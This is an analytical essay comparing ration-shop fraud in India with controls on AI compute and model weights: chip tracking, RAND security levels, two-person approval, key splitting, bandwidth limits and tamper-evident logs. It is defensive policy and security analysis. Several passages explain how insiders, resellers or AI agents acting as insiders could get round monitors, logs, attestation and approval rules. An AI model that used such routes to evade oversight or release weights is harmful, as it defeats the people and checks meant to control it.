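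A dealer and a real customer have to agree on how to divide today's grain and what to report. They have opposite interests in the division, but both gain from reporting full delivery, because any smaller figure leaves them less to divide next time. Suppose a woman is entitled to 5 kg and her dealer always keeps a fifth. If she signs for 5 kg, she takes home 4 kg now and can expect 4 kg next month. If she insists on recording the 4 kg she received, the government sends 4 kg next month, the dealer keeps a fifth again, and she gets 3.2 kg. Honest reporting therefore leaves her with 0.8 kg less next month and the dealer with 0.2 kg less.

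Muralidharan and colleagues trace the problem to the government's only penalty in the model, sending less grain, which punishes the customer along with the dealer. If the government instead fined the dealer and let the customer collect her full ration at another shop, she would have much less reason to lie.

The dealer now needs her signature to get his next delivery, which gives her some bargaining power, and she may be able to demand 4.5 kg before she signs. But if she refuses to sign, she loses next month's food, while he loses the grain for one customer out of hundreds. The model therefore doesn't predict whether b will rise or fall.

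The reform could also hurt customers who had been getting a fair deal. A dealer who can no longer take the grain of absent customers may try to make up the loss from those who come. Dealers also have costs to cover, including bribes. In the areas still waiting for the devices, dealers who answered a question about bribes estimated that a new shop licence would require about 76,590 rupees in bribes on average. A dealer who borrowed money for the bribe still has to repay it after the reform.

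The records from Jharkhand fit the model's prediction about signatures. During reconciliation, households generally told the survey teams that they had received less than the devices showed. The model doesn't establish why each household signed, and some may not have known what the dealer had entered.

Some of a cloud reseller's customers have no reason to report a false record. A university that gets 800 of its 1,000 hours is a victim, like the woman with 4 kg, and might complain if the provider promised to make up the missing hours. But a forbidden customer that has bribed the reseller is getting what it paid for. The customer and the reseller both want the false record, so requiring both to sign it adds no protection.

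### Reconciling a ration shop

Before the devices arrived, Jharkhand sent each shop its full quota every month, however much the shop had given out the month before, partly because it had no timely record of sales. In July 2017 it began to subtract the rice and wheat that each shop should have had left. It could in principle have done so with records from some other source, but the devices supplied them quickly, and a ghost couldn't sign. The official formula, which Muralidharan and colleagues set out, was:

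shipment = entitlements + carried-over claims − stock on paper

If the result was negative, the shop got nothing. Stock on paper is the previous month's figure plus the latest shipment, minus the amount customers signed for. Carried-over claims are rations that customers did not collect last month and could still ask for. The example below leaves them out.

Suppose a shop's customers are entitled to 1,000 kg a month, and the government sends the shop the full amount. The dealer hands over 700 kg, but the customers sign for 800 kg. The other 300 kg goes missing each month. The customers signed for 100 kg of it, and the records show the remaining 200 kg as still in the shop because nobody signed for it.

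With reconciliation, the government sees 200 kg in stock on paper after the first month and sends 800 kg. If customers again receive 700 kg and sign for 800 kg, the paper stock stays at 200 kg, so the government keeps sending 800 kg. The monthly loss falls from 300 kg to 100 kg, and customers get as much as before.

| | Paper stock at start (kg) | Shipped (kg) | Signed for (kg) | Handed over (kg) | Lost this month (kg) |
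|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full shipments | Ignored | 1,000 | 800 | 700 | 300 |
| Reconciled after one month | 200 | 800 | 800 | 700 | 100 |
| Reconciled after eleven months | 2,200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The saving depends on customers refusing to sign for the missing 200 kg. If the dealer gets them to sign for all 1,000 kg but still hands over only 700 kg, the paper stock disappears, the government goes back to sending 1,000 kg, and 300 kg goes missing each month as before. Reconciliation would have found nothing wrong with the transactions in San Kuchia, where customers got a third of their grain and the dealer recorded that they had received all of it.

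The table's bottom row shows what happens if the government waits eleven months and then deducts all the accumulated stock from the dealer's next shipment. The paper stock is 11 × 200 = 2,200 kg, more than double the monthly entitlement, so the next shipment is zero. The dealer has already sold that grain and has nothing to hand out. The loss for the month is also zero, so an official who measured only diversion would see this as a success.

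Under the strict formula, the shop wouldn't recover by itself. Customers would have no grain to sign for, so the recorded stock would stay at 2,200 kg and the next shipment would be zero too. Before the government sent anything, the dealer would have to buy more than 1,200 kg on the open market and get customers to sign for it. Alternatively, an official could write off the old stock and restart the shop's account at zero, which would forgive the past theft but let customers get grain again.

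Jharkhand chose to deduct old stock from its dealers' shipments. Some dealers had used the devices for eleven months and others for about two. When the reconciled shipments began, both households and dealers lost grain. But officials cut shipments by far less than the formula required. Each extra kilo of recorded stock should have reduced the next shipment by one kilo. Muralidharan and colleagues found that the reduction was about 0.07 kg at first and 0.03 kg by the fourth month. At 0.07, a recorded stock of 2,200 kg would have reduced a shipment by roughly 150 kg instead of eliminating it.

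Average recorded stock also began to fall in May 2017, two months before reconciliation, although the recorded deliveries and sales implied that it should have risen and then levelled off. By September many shops had a negative balance, as if they had given out more grain than they had received. Muralidharan and colleagues had no explanation for the missing stock, but they link the overall leniency to accounts of dealers resisting and pressing for exceptions. Whatever the reason, the government wasn't following its own ledger, and a dealer with influence over the people who kept the ledger had less to fear.

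Paper stock can also be wrong when nobody has stolen anything. If an offline device fails to upload its sales, the grain that customers took home still counts as stock, and an honest dealer gets a smaller delivery. Officials at the 2022 hearing admitted this had happened to some dealers and didn't know how to fix it. Other dealers said the state had sent them no grain for the months in which they gave out none, while the officials insisted that these dealers had enough left over. Someone would have had to look in the storerooms to find out who was right.

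### Metering compute

A cloud provider has better records than a food department because its own machines measure what it delivers. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose using these measurements to help governments check what AI developers do. They argue that a provider can probably tell how much computing a customer used, and whether the customer was training a large model or running a finished one, without reading the customer's code or data. Billing information and basic technical data about the hardware would be enough. To establish what data went into the training, or whether a developer ran a particular safety test, the provider would need access to the customer's code and data, or new methods that let customers prove such facts without revealing the rest.

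A reseller can't easily change the provider's meter, but it can choose which customer the hours are recorded under. Take the university that pays for 1,000 hours and gets 800 while another customer uses the rest. If all the reseller's customers share one account, the provider sees 1,000 hours and has no reason to object. If each customer has a separate account, the meter shows 800 hours for the university, and the provider can ask the university how many it paid for. The provider may also notice the other customer. Separate accounts help less if the reseller has opened an account in the university's name and given the login to the other customer. Even then, the university could spot the extra hours if the provider sent it a statement directly.

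The meter is less useful when the provider is dishonest. Heim and colleagues count AI companies that run their own data centres as providers, so that a company can't escape the rules by calling its usage internal. Such a company owns the chips, writes the log and has an interest in what it shows. A regulator that receives only the company's totals is in roughly the same position as Jharkhand was when it relied on its dealers' paper ledgers.

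Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a stronger method called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a registry of what its chips have done, outsiders verify the entries, and the operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. For example, 10,000 chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors can verify 6.9 million of them, 300,000 remain. That is well short of the training threshold of 2.8 million chip-hours in the earlier example, but the same remainder every month would reach it in just over nine months. The inspectors therefore have to keep a running total, as the food department does with paper stock.

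Verifying the entries is the hard part, because an operator could describe a forbidden training run as something harmless. Inspectors could repeat a sample of the declared work and check whether the results match. This requires a data centre that both sides trust with the developer's secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They also doubt that outside measurements such as power consumption could classify the work if a well-resourced government wanted to disguise it.

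American rules are less ambitious and mostly rely on what data centres tell their suppliers. The November 2026 licensing rule for overseas data centres applies when a supplier knows that a restricted customer will get access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of the chips' peak speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that 12 million units equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that linked data centres that share work count together, so an operator can't stay under the limit by spreading a customer's work across connected buildings.

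The limit restricts the size of the installation but not how long the customer uses it. At 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, the round figure used earlier, 750 chips running at full speed would reach 10²⁵ operations in about five months. A regulator worried about the training of large models would need to measure chip-hours as well as count chips.

The supplier has to look into the data centre's customers to show that it didn't know of a forbidden use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that the Bureau of Industry and Security expects suppliers to keep records of the data centre's own know-your-customer checks. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that suppliers must ask whether any customers are subject to the restrictions, and that a refusal or an inadequate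 answer is a warning sign.

It is sensible to be suspicious when a data centre doesn't report its customers, and this resembles the bargaining model's rule that no grain is given without a record. But a colluding data centre will send a customer list that looks in order, and the supplier has little reason to question it because it wants to sell more chips.

### Counting and locating chips

Someone who doesn't work for the distributor can count the chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Inspectors could start immediately, without new technology, if the operator or its government let them in. But a count wouldn't show who had used the chips over the internet.

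Congress has been considering such a requirement. The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026, would make exporters secure advanced AI chips with a mechanism for detecting diversion. In December, Eastland reported that the version headed for the annual defence bill would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for chips sent abroad.

The mechanism chosen will determine how much the act depends on distributors. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, lists three possibilities: inspections, statements by companies and location signals from the chips. A company's statement that its chips are where they should be is the easiest to falsify. Requiring one may still deter a large firm that fears prosecution, but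 a shell company formed to resell one shipment has little to lose by lying.

Inspections can also fail if the operator knows when they will happen. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee's text called for "periodic" audits or inventories without requiring surprise visits. An operator with a few weeks' notice could move unauthorised equipment out, or borrow chips to fill the gaps. Rehman, who has no legal training, also notes that the text gave the Commerce Department up to a year to introduce the first requirements, and allowed but did not require it to keep a register of each chip's location and end user. Without such a register, an inspector who didn't record serial numbers might count 1,000 chips in each of two data centres and not realise that half of them were the same chips.

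In a remote location check, a computer sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key to show which chip sent it. The reply time limits how far away the chip can be. A signal in optical fibre travels roughly 200 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than one millisecond, the chip is at most about 100 km away. A slow reply proves much less, because network traffic can also delay a reply from a nearby chip.

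The method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but it might not distinguish a data centre in Singapore from one just across the strait in Malaysia.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's tracking requirements untested and possibly infeasible. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the act, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when reporters asked about it.

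Nvidia then went some way towards doing it. On 30 November it said that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software already covered more than 100,000 chips, and it uses server data and communication delays to assess where they are, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start.

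TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that the operator installs a program on its own servers to read data from the chips and send it to Nvidia. On the two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the system also provides attestation, which is cryptographic proof that the hardware is genuine and its configuration intact. The system doesn't provide attestation for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

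The operator controls the machine that produces the evidence, so it can switch the reporting program off and, on older chips, may be able to send false data. Attestation makes false data harder to send, but Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracts a chip's secret key can fake its location by having another device reply in its place. Nvidia also plans to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. It would need to treat a chip that stops reporting as possibly missing and send someone to check, because a smuggler would rather claim that a server is broken than let it report from the wrong country.

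Records from outside the data centre would be harder for the operator to alter. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. If the disclosures come from the operators, officials can compare them with customs files and the electricity company's meter. If an operator claims to run 10,000 chips at about a kilowatt each, its data centre should draw at least 10 megawatts. If it draws only 4 megawatts, many of the chips are idle or somewhere else. But a normal electricity bill wouldn't show whether the customer using the chips was permitted to use them.

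### Usage logs

When a developer sells access to a model, the developer's logs can record which account sent each request, when, and how long the reply was. These records can expose a vetted company that passes its access on to others. For example, an account registered to a security team of six might be active at every hour of the day from several countries. A downstream provider that sends all its customers' requests through one account hides these patterns, so the developer depends on the provider's log to tell the customers apart. The provider can alter that log or leave customers out of it.

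Logs are less help with stolen weights. An engineer who copies the file for a buyer may leave the same log entry as one who copies it for work, since both are permitted to read it. The developer could check each copy against an approved task and a known destination, but only if the log is complete. An engineer who also administers the logging system could delete the entry, and the developer might never learn that the extra copy exists.

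## The case for splitting authority and enforcing limits in hardware

Identity checks and account checks both leave one person able to release compute or model weights. A cloud reseller who has examined a customer's passport can still activate the account, and an engineer can still copy the weights even if a log records it. Many security engineers would rather require several people for any large release and have hardware enforce the limits so that staff can't waive them.

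For compute, splitting authority could mean that the salesperson who signs up a customer can't also raise that customer's spending limit, or that a reseller can't open a large account until somebody at the cloud provider agrees. A dishonest salesperson or reseller would then need an accomplice to supply a forbidden customer. The argument is stronger for weights, because nobody can recall a copied file after discovering the theft in a log.

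### Five security levels

The usual scale for weight security has five levels and comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND. Its researchers interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, including two specialists in insider threats. They listed 38 "attack vectors", or ways to steal weights, and asked the experts how feasible each one was for attackers with different resources.

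Five of the 38 attack vectors RAND identifies work mainly through people. An attacker can bribe or persuade an employee, extort one, or train an agent to apply for a job. An attacker can also gain leverage over the whole company, for instance by investing in it, or get access with its executives' knowledge. RAND thinks recruiting an employee is easier than most people assume, because the recruiter can lie about who he is. An engineer who believes her company is too secretive might help what she thinks is a transparency campaign, without knowing she is working for a foreign government.

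Each security level (SL) describes the attackers that a system should stop. SL1 covers amateurs, and SL2 covers professional criminals who make a moderate effort. SL3 adds well-known criminal hacking groups and insiders, such as disgruntled employees. SL4 covers most operations by leading state hackers, and SL5 covers the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

The scale therefore covers insiders only from SL3, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. A company at SL2 can have encrypted storage, guarded data centres and good passwords and still not be secure against its own engineers.

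To reach SL3, a company keeps the weights in a few central places where employees can't freely copy them. It gives fewer people access and requires them to use software that is hard to misuse for copying. It also runs an insider-threat programme, with background checks for all employees and further screening every six months for those with access to the weights. Colleagues can provide useful warnings. RAND cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

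SL3 calls for two independent layers of defence, each of which should hold if the other fails completely. SL4 calls for four layers and SL5 for eight. SL4 adds confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted in memory while a chip is using them. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve with existing products.

The levels depend on expert judgement, and the experts disagreed most about the highest ones. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Nobody has tested the levels the way researchers tested fingerprint devices in Jharkhand. They are a reasonable guide to what a company should install, but the company can't use them to estimate how many thefts it will prevent.

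### Which insiders a company plans for

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the measures that accompanied the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. AI Safety Level 3 is Anthropic's own standard and doesn't correspond exactly to SL3. Employees who need access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights and requires extra reviews for some changes to sensitive code.

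The standard covers "basic" insiders but excludes "sophisticated" ones and those compromised by a state. "Basic" and "sophisticated" refer to an employee's permissions, not their skill. A basic insider has no access to the systems that process the weights, while a sophisticated insider has standing access or can request temporary access. An ordinary research engineer who can request an hour's access to the weights therefore counts as sophisticated and falls outside the standard.

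The second-person rule applies to these people, so Anthropic had a control aimed at them, but it didn't claim the control was sufficient. In a shorter statement, Anthropic promised further work on sophisticated insiders.

The company has since rewritten the policy behind the standard. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research centre, explains that the new policy introduced a public list of goals, including research projects aimed at unprecedented levels of security. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had launched those projects. The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. The exclusion of sophisticated insiders is therefore evidence of the company's position in May 2025, but not necessarily of its position now.

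Other laboratories may have been no further ahead. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a task force that wants to make SL5 available to American laboratories, estimated in her talk *Security* that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She based this on her dealings with the companies, not on an audit. If she was right, many were only starting to reach the level at which a security plan has to consider insiders.

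In July 2026 RAND extended its scale to the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) identifies 44 ways to steal this knowledge. Its main recommendation is compartmentalisation, giving each person only the part they need. A valuable technique may be a few lines of code, and a researcher can pass it on in a conversation. Approval rules and limits on data transfer work much better for a huge file than for something an employee can remember.

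### Fewer people with narrower permissions

Under the principle of least privilege, each person gets only the access their job requires. At SL3, RAND would give nobody permanent access, and would let at most 100 people run code of their choice on the weights, with limits on what they can take out. At most 50 could work with the weights directly, on a network with no outside connections, and at most 20 could make copies.

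A company can keep these numbers low by giving most researchers the kind of interface that Shah and colleagues suggest, which lets them use the model without handling the file. Security staff have to examine every function in the interface, including those that look harmless. For example, a function that reveals one weight per call will reveal all of them to someone who calls it often enough.

Least privilege protects the weights from most employees and from outsiders who steal an ordinary employee's password. It does much less against the 20 people who can make copies, or against programmers who collude to hide a copying function in the software. Some experts RAND consulted insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

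### The arithmetic of two signatures

Multi-party authorisation requires two or more of the people who still have access to approve an action. Suppose 20 employees can approve a copy of the weights, and assume for illustration that each independently has a 2% chance of being willing to help a thief.

If the copy requires only one approval, the thief needs at least one willing person among the 20. The chance of this is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If it requires two approvals, the thief needs at least two willing people. The chance of exactly one is 20 × 0.02 × 0.98¹⁹, or about 27%, which leaves about 6% for two or more.

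In both cases the thief can choose whom to ask. If the system picks the two approvers at random, a request succeeds only when both are willing, and the chance of that is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04%, or one in 2,500. The second signature cut the risk to less than a fifth of its original level, and random selection cut it by a further factor of 150.

Reducing the number of approvers helps mainly when the thief can choose among them. With 10 approvers instead of 20, the chance that at least two are willing to collude falls from 6% to 1.6%. The chance that two randomly selected approvers are both willing is 0.04% in both cases.

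A thief who can keep resubmitting a request is more likely to succeed. Two willing people among 20 make up one of 190 possible pairs, so the system will probably select them eventually. After 100 attempts, the overall chance of success rises from 0.04% to about 2.7%. The system should therefore flag a refusal for investigation and prevent the requester from trying again with new approvers.

Two-person rules also differ in whether the requester counts as one of the two. Under Anthropic's rule, an employee asks for access and a second person approves. If the employee is the thief, only one more person has to be willing. With 20 possible approvers, the chance of getting a willing one is 33% if the employee can choose among them and 2% if the system chooses. A company that wants two independent approvals to protect against a dishonest requester needs three people in total.

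### When the approvers aren't independent

The 0.04% figure holds only if each approver's willingness to collude is independent of the others', which is unlikely in a real company. Conspirators recruit people they know. A corrupt engineer can tell a foreign agent which colleagues have debts or resent management, and can vouch for the agent to a friend. If one approver being willing raises the chance that another is willing from 2% to 20%, the chance that both members of a random pair are willing becomes 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.4%.

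Approvers may also share a manager. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the manager is corrupt and can get anyone on the team to sign, and that otherwise each approver has about a 1% chance of being willing to sign. Each approver still has about a 2% chance of signing overall. But two approvers selected at random will now both sign about 1% of the time, because a corrupt manager can get both signatures.

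Approving requests out of habit can do more damage than corruption. Someone who receives dozens of legitimate requests a week may stop reading them. If two approvers each independently accept 30% of requests without looking, a thief who bribes no one will still get a request past both of them unread 9% of the time.

| Assumption about the approvers | Chance that two randomly selected approvers both sign |
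|---|---|
| Each is willing 2% of the time, independently | 0.04% |
| One willing approver raises the chance for another to 20% | 0.4% |
| Half of each person's 2% risk comes from a shared manager | About 1% |
| Each accepts 30% of requests without reading them | At least 9% |

These numbers are invented, but they suggest that approvers should come from different teams and report to different managers. Approvers should also receive few enough requests to read each one, and enough information to tell whether it makes sense. An approver who sees only a colleague's name and "needed for debugging" can do little more than trust the colleague.

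AI agents are a new kind of insider and pose the same problem. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, and it may use the login of the employee who started it. Like Shah and colleagues, Thiergart would treat agents as insiders, since they may act in ways that security staff have never dealt with. If an agent's approval counts as a separate signature, an employee who controls two agents may be able to approve their own request. Two copies of the same model aren't independent either, because a misleading document that fools one will probably fool the other. In 2025 Anthropic was already using Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. For access to weights, a safer rule would be to give each agent its own temporary login with limited permissions and never count its approval as one of the required signatures.

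### Splitting a key

Software enforces ordinary approval rules, so someone who controls the software may be able to bypass the second signature. Key sharing enforces the requirement mathematically. The company encrypts the weights and divides the key among n people so that any k of them can rebuild it, while a smaller group learns nothing about it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979.

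The simplest version requires two people and uses a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7. The company picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives three people one point each, (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line through their points and find the secret where it crosses the axis. One person alone can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. To require three people, the company uses a curve that takes three points to determine. Real systems use arithmetic with remainders so that a single share reveals nothing about the secret.

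Suppose a company gives shares to five people and requires three. If each person independently has a 2% chance of being corruptible, the chance that at least three are corruptible is about 0.008%. However, three people can also lock everyone else out by refusing to take part or losing their shares. Requiring more shares makes theft harder but lockouts more likely.

If the holders of a split key combine their shares on an ordinary computer, whoever controls that computer can copy the rebuilt key and use it later without anyone else's share. The holders should therefore combine their shares inside a device that uses the key without revealing it. Even then, if the device sends the decrypted weights to an ordinary server, that server's administrator can copy them.

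RAND's proposal for SL5 would remove this last step by keeping the weights inside a sealed device. The device could run the model and do limited further training, but it would have no function for releasing the weights, however many employees asked it to. In 2024 RAND knew of no such device.

### Limiting how much data can leave

Because model weights are large and most research results are small, a developer can protect the weights by limiting how much data leaves the machines that hold them, a measure known as egress bandwidth control. One option that RAND describes would let each of up to 50 researchers take out 1 gigabyte (GB) a month. A large model can fill 1,000 GB, so a single dishonest researcher would need more than 83 years to remove it.

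Colluders can combine their allowances, and they may not need the whole file. RAND warns that a model still works fairly well when each weight is rounded to 4 bits, and that in some designs a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. If the original 1,000 GB file uses 16 bits for each weight, a quarter of the weights at 4 bits each would take up 62.5 GB (1,000 × ¼ × ¼). One researcher would need just over five years to take out that much, five would need about a year, and all 50 would need less than six weeks.

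Fifty researchers who used their full allowances would take out 600 GB, so the company needs a limit on the total as well as on each person. RAND suggests keeping the total below 1% of the weights' size per year, which would be 10 GB here.

At SL4, hardware would cap the total, for example through cables too slow to exceed it. RAND suggests a limit of about 5% of the weights per year but says the figure needs more research. For the same model, that is 50 GB a year, so a thief would need 15 months to take 62.5 GB. By then the developer might have noticed, or the model might be out of date.

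The experts argued about whether developers could operate under such limits. A service that sends 10 KB of text a day to each of a million users would send 10 GB a day in total and use up a 50 GB allowance in five days. A developer could divide the service among dozens of sites with separate limits, but each site would need its own copy of the weights, which would give insiders more places to steal from.

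In 2025, Anthropic described its bandwidth limits as preliminary. It expected eventually to make them low enough that it would be very hard to steal the weights before anyone noticed. A software limit depends on the network administrators who set it. Even a hardware limit won't stop data centre staff from working together to carry a storage drive out of the building, so the company has to guard the building too.

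### Running a model without exposing its weights

Encryption protects stored weights, but a computer normally has to decrypt them before it can run the model. An administrator of that computer may then be able to read them from memory. This matters especially when a developer rents machines, because the cloud company's staff are insiders the developer didn't hire and can't dismiss.

Confidential computing is meant to keep those administrators out. The processor sets aside a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that the rest of the machine can't read. It loads a program there, calculates a short digital fingerprint of it, and signs the fingerprint with a secret key built into the hardware. The developer can use this signed statement, called an attestation, to check that the chip is genuine and is running an approved program. The developer sends the weights only after this check,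 and encrypts them so that nothing outside the sealed area can read them.

RAND recommends that the chip generate the encryption key itself and never release it, and that the approved program decrypt the weights, run the model and return only the model's answers. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this would be a major improvement. But in mid-2024 the versions of this technology for AI chips weren't ready for everyday use and had no protection against physical attacks, so someone who could open the server might still have gained access. Nvidia's newer chips can provide attestation, but proof that a chip is genuine doesn't by itself show that the weights are sealed inside it.

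Confidential computing can stop one or more cloud administrators if they have no influence over the approved program, but it can't stop the people who write and approve that program. If they approve one that leaks the weights, the attestation will correctly confirm that the chip is running an approved program. The approval of new programs therefore needs several signatures as well. An insider at the chip maker with access to its signing keys could also make a fake chip look genuine.

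Logs record what people did with their access, as long as nobody can secretly change them. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains a fingerprint of the entry before it. If an administrator deletes entry 500, the fingerprint in entry 501 no longer matches the entry before it. He could hide the deletion by recalculating every fingerprint from that point on, so somebody outside his control has to keep a copy of the latest one. At SL4, RAND recommends sending the log over a one-way connection to a separate network, where the hardware prevents anyone from editing it.

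If someone else keeps a separate log, an engineer who copies the weights and also runs the logging system would need that person's help to hide the copying. But the separate log can't include an action that the monitoring system never detected. It is most useful for deterring employees who expect someone to read it.

### Research, emergencies and administrators

Researchers object that these controls slow them down. A scientist who has an idea in the evening may have to wait until the next day for two approvals and a security review. RAND acknowledges that many existing tools, including popular ones for debugging models and studying their internals, require full access to the weights. Developers would have to rebuild those tools or move the work to an isolated room.

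The higher security levels would also change how people work together. Thiergart, who wants laboratories to reach SL5, thinks that the compartmentalisation used in secret government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, and that American security clearances take too long. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to interfere more with researchers' work when it protects knowledge than when it protects weights, because protecting knowledge could mean restricting researchers' travel and conversations.

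For weights, the burden of strict access rules depends largely on how many people need the file itself. If most can do their work through software that returns only results, the rules affect a small group and everyone else can work much as before. Building that software takes time, and a company racing its competitors may put it off, but the likely delay doesn't show that the controls are unworkable.

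Emergencies are harder to plan for. If the service fails at three in the morning and one of the two approvers is asleep, engineers will want a way round the rule. RAND warns that an attacker might disrupt an important service in the hope that staff will bypass their defences to repair it, for example by connecting outside equipment to an isolated system. At SL5 the company would have to keep the rule even if that meant leaving the service down. It would also have no way to recover a lost encryption key, so the data would be lost too.

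Few commercial developers would accept that for everyday operations. A company could more practically keep enough approvers on call in different time zones that even an emergency request needs two people. It can let emergency access expire after an hour and have someone from another team review what happened. It should also count how often staff use the emergency route, because if they use it every week, it has become a routine way to get access. In 2025 Anthropic still listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its plans.

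The most serious difficulty is that somebody has to administer the controls. An administrator who can add names to the list of approvers can appoint two friends, and one who can edit the approval software can remove the requirement for a second signature. With 20 official approvers and three such administrators, 23 people might be able to release the weights, and each administrator may be able to do it alone.

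The company can require two people to approve changes to the control system too. RAND stresses that no emergency command or alternative login should be able to bypass this. At SL4, RAND would also delay changes to the software that controls access to the weights by at least 24 hours, giving more people a chance to notice a malicious one. This helps when a small group of administrators is corrupt and their colleagues are paying attention. It does little if the whole team is involved or if nobody looks at the proposed changes.

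Senior executives can defeat many of these arrangements because they appoint the approvers and can dismiss anyone who refuses. RAND recommends giving employees clear instructions for reporting improper access outside the company, for example to the FBI, when a senior official is involved.

A company could also require one of the approvals to come from an outside organisation, such as the cloud provider that stores the weights. Conspirators would then need help from people with different employers, managers and access systems. This would make collusion harder but not impossible. In the Uttar Pradesh ration fraud, investigators alleged that private dealers and government officials had worked together for years.

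## The case that strict checks shut out legitimate users

Every check takes honest users time and paperwork and sometimes shuts them out, while people who collude can often adapt to it. Drèze and Khera, along with many food-rights campaigners, have long made this objection to India's fingerprint checks for food rations. Activists and researchers cited by The Wire, an Indian news site, say that most of the missing grain is lost because dealers give people less than they are owed. On this view, the state makes its poorest citizens prove who they are but does not check how much grain the dealer gives them.

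Strict checks on who can rent compute may also shut out legitimate users. A front company with a good lawyer may have better paperwork than a graduate student who wants to rent a few chips.

### Jharkhand's deleted cards

In March 2017, Jharkhand's chief secretary said the state would cancel every ration card without an Aadhaar link. Muralidharan and colleagues later checked a sample of 3,901 cards from ten randomly selected districts. According to The Wire, the state had cancelled 213 of them between 2016 and 2018, and cards without a link were more likely to be cancelled. Of the 213, 26 were fake and 187, or about 88%, belonged to real households.

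The Wire adds that these households qualified for rations, but the survey established only that they existed. Some may have grown too rich for the programme, so 88% is the most that could have been wrongful. Delhi, for example, cancelled about 180,000 cards in July 2026, some 144,000 of them because the family earned more than 120,000 rupees a year, according to The Pioneer's *Delhi govt cancels 1.79 lakh ration cards for violating eligibility criteria* (2026). These households were real, but tax officials had found that they had at least one member earning over 600,000 rupees, and few people would call their removal unjust.

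Jharkhand's deletions are harder to defend, because a missing Aadhaar link doesn't indicate a household's income. When ghost cards are rare, a rule that cancels every unlinked card will mostly remove real households. Suppose a state has 10,000 cards, 200 of them ghosts, and clerical mistakes leave 5% of real households without a link. The rule removes all 200 ghosts along with 490 real households, so 71% of the deletions affect real households. If the state applies the rule again when only 20 ghosts remain, that share rises to 96%. Each clean-up therefore removes more real households for each ghost, unless clerks also make fewer mistakes.

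Whether a deletion rule is worthwhile depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let p be the chance that a suspect card is illegitimate, L the loss from leaving it active and C the harm of cutting off a legitimate household. Cancelling makes sense if

p × L > (1 − p) × C

To justify a rule that deleted 26 fake cards and 187 real ones, the loss from each fake card would have to be more than seven times the harm to each real household. That is implausible, since the ration is the same in both cases and the real household may need it to eat. But if half of the 187 households were ineligible, the correct deletions would outnumber the wrongful ones, and the rule would be much easier to defend. The survey didn't record how many were ineligible.

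Santoshi Kumari, an eleven-year-old girl in Jharkhand, died in October 2017 after her family lost its ration card. The state's food minister confirmed that officials had cancelled the card because it was not linked to Aadhaar. The government blamed her death on malaria, while activists and neighbours said the family had no food. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate recipients lost access to benefits at some point because of the state's reforms.

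### Fingerprints that don't match

A household that keeps its ration card still has to pass the fingerprint check every month. *Aadhaar Authentication Failure in the Public Distribution System of Andhra Pradesh* (Singh and Chhatre, 2019) examined the records of 3.77 million cards that people tried to use between 1 and 16 December 2017. Authentication failed for 94,030 of them, or 2.5%. In 92% of the failures, the fingerprint didn't match the one on file, and most of the rest involved invalid or missing Aadhaar data.

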